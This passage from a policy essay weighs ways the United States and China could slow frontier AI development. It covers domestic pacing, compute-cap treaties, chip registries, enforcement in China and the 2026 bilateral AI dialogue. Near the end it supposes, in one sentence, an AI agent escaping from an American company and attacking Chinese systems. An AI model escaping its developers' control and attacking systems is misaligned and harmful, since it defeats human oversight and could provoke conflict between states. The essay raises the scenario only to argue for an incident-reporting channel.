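*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, disputes that the United States can hold China back this way, noting that DeepSeek produced advanced models despite the export controls. The controls didn't stop Chinese progress, but they may have slowed it, since DeepSeek might have done better with more chips. Jack Clark of Anthropic made that point at the time.

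The essay's other objection is that treating AI as a contest one country must win makes the contest more dangerous. If the United States or China believed the other was about to build AGI, it might attack the other's data centres, or China might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. A shared safety regime would also be impossible without China's participation. Later events only partly support this objection. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before President Trump met President Xi in November, and the two governments still discussed AI safety, but they haven't agreed on any limits.

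### Slowing down without losing the lead

The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing is worthwhile even if China doesn't join at first. China might choose to follow, because its government also wants AI to be safe. If China didn't follow, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead, and the experience would help with a later agreement.

It also replies that American developers can't yet protect their models against a determined state, so if they race to build a superhuman AI, China may steal a copy soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, though not the most capable states.

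This argument is persuasive only if the slowdown improves security. A limit on capability research wouldn't by itself make developers protect their models, so the law would also need to require that protection.

Like a chance of repeal, a promise to speed up again gives developers less reason to prepare for the limit. The government could reduce this problem by announcing in advance the conditions under which it would loosen the limit. For example, it might loosen the limit by a fixed amount if official tests found that the best Chinese model was less than three months behind the best American one. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, and perhaps to neglect their own security, since China's theft of a model would bring the loosening closer. The government would therefore need its own measurements of Chinese progress and separate penalties for poor security.

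IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends extending the lead to give the government more time. Its proposals include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and common standards for protecting models from theft. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute in other countries without their help. These measures could make a domestic limit last longer, but China may see them as an attempt to win the race, which would make a limit covering both countries harder to negotiate.

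### Three designs for an international limit

The AI Futures Project estimates that an international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with about a year from domestic pacing. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China have to join first, and other countries follow. Companies would need permits to build computing capacity, and all AI research would be public, which would help each country check what the other was doing. The project doesn't recommend that the United States publish all its AI research alone, since Chinese companies would benefit without giving anything in return.

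The two countries would modify their data centres so that the chips could serve customers but not train models. This would take preparation, and if they wanted to stop training at short notice, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a while because neither could verify what the other's chips were doing. They would also find it harder to agree on auditors than a single government would to choose them.

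The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. Developers could keep training existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the treaty would allow for a new model.

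The treaty would also require monitoring of every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore do ordinary work without inspectors but couldn't realistically exceed the cap.

If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match GPT-4's within three years. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. That ban is much harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because a few researchers with a whiteboard can improve an algorithm.

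Belfield's proposal depends less on agreement between the two leading countries. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would certify countries that properly regulate their frontier developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and inspectors would check at random that chips were still where they should be. Chips might later contain features that help with these checks.

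The countries that make the chips and chipmaking equipment would have to join, but they could begin without China. A country that wanted the chips would then have a reason to regulate its developers. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

| Design | Who must join | What it limits | How inspectors find breaches | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan A* | The United States and China, then others | New computing capacity and the pace of frontier development | Auditors inside companies, equipment in data centres, public research | Each side could destroy the other's compute if the agreement collapsed |
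| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | New training runs above 10^24 FLOP, further training above 10^23, and dangerous research | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Pressure that starts with sanctions and could end in sabotage or force |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Countries that supply chips, then those that want them | Chip exports to countries without certified regulation | A chip registry, random audits and an international agency | Loss of access to new chips |

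A low cap leaves a wide margin below the most dangerous models, but it requires inspectors to find much smaller hidden sites. Ten thousand undeclared H100s running at 40% utilization would exceed MIRI's cap in three days but take more than nine months to exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Conditional chip access works only on countries that need foreign chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy with a licence, as it tried to build its own. Trump said in November that China would make chips itself if America refused to sell them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The H200 is a second-tier product, so low demand for it doesn't show that China would turn down the best chips. But the offer of access will lose value as Chinese chips improve. Conditional access also depends on a reliable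 seller, and Washington has repeatedly revised its export controls.

Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with private companies. Gathering the largest training runs in a few secure facilities would remove much of the competition between Western developers. But it might also make China race harder, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's final phase.

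### When an agreement ends

A long pause can make the eventual race faster. Countries may keep building data centres to serve customers, then turn all those chips to capability research when the agreement collapses. The AI Futures Project calls this unused potential "dry tinder".

The table extends Gan's 12-month pause to longer pauses. It assumes that compute still doubles every six months and that developers return to their old research share after the pause.

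| Length of pause | Compute when it ends, relative to the start | Length of the takeoff period afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 months |
| 1 year | 4 times | 11 months |
| 2 years | 16 times | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 64 times | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 1 month |

Companies would have less reason to buy chips if they weren't allowed to train better models, so compute probably couldn't grow a thousandfold in five years. The direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers. A pause still helps if safety researchers use the time well, but if the agreement collapsed after three years, governments could have less than four months to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken 18 months.

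The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". As in nuclear deterrence, each side would be able to destroy the other's stored chips, so neither could expect to gain by leaving the agreement and racing ahead with them. The threat is credible only if each country knows where most of the other's chips are, so hidden chips would weaken it. The arrangement could also be dangerous in a crisis, because a government that expected the other to leave might strike first. The project considers the idea less important for domestic pacing, which wouldn't last long enough to build up as much spare compute.

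Limiting the number of chips would reduce the problem at its source. The permits in *Plan A* could do this if the governments issued few enough of them, though customers would then have less access to AI. Chips modified to serve customers but not train models would also help if changing them back took months and inspectors could see it happening. An agreement could require long notice before a country left and lower the share of compute allowed for research as the total grew, but neither provision would bind a government that left without notice.

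### Would a treaty hold inside China?

If China signed an agreement, that wouldn't guarantee that Chinese developers obeyed it. Many proposals assume that each country will have a regulator free from political pressure. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would pause the most powerful AI for 20 years and rely on independent national regulators that could close down projects and revoke licences. China's political system makes that independence unlikely.

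Several cases suggest how enforcement could fail:

- In 2020, Chinese authorities halted the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group days before it was due. The case shows that political priorities can decide how regulators treat a large company, although here they led to tougher treatment.
- During a national campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, switched off monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. A province that saw an AI company as a source of jobs and prestige might protect it in the same way.
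- The retailer Pinduoduo released apps that exploited weaknesses in the Android operating system to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Its internal oversight was too weak to prevent this, so inspectors couldn't rely on a similar company's own compliance staff.

China's government could also change its mind and leave a treaty. Leaving could cut off its access to foreign chips, but that matters less once China can make enough good chips itself.

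However, enforcement of pollution rules improved when Beijing bypassed local officials and sent its own inspectors. If the central government wanted to enforce an AI treaty, it could do the same, and it would have far fewer sites to inspect than there were polluting factories. It might also use the Communist Party committees already inside technology companies.

Civil nuclear inspections show that international inspection can work in China without an independent regulator. The IAEA inspects Chinese facilities alongside national agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. This only partly supports the case for an AI treaty, because China already has nuclear weapons and chooses which civil facilities to open to inspection. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need access to every large data centre, including any that the armed forces use.

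The United States has these weaknesses too. Volkswagen deceived American regulators for years, and a new American president revoked the first federal compute threshold as soon as he took office. Chinese negotiators have as much reason as American ones to ask whether the other side's promises would last. A treaty would therefore need checks that don't depend on trusting either country's regulator, such as chip tracking and inspections by the other side.

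### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said the next exchange would take place in or by November.

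On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These aims are modest, since neither would limit how fast companies could develop AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

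Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start. During the same trip, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Reports of the summit don't describe a separate session of the dialogue. The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

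British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt an AI safety pact when he hosts its leaders in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a report by Politico. He would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what the pact would contain.

The incident channel could be useful even without an agreement on pace. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese systems, a quick warning might stop Beijing from thinking the attack was deliberate. The dialogue could also prepare for a limit that neither government is ready to accept yet. IFP recommends using it to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to develop ways of verifying an agreement. The two countries could start by testing inspection equipment at one data centre in each, before either has to slow down.
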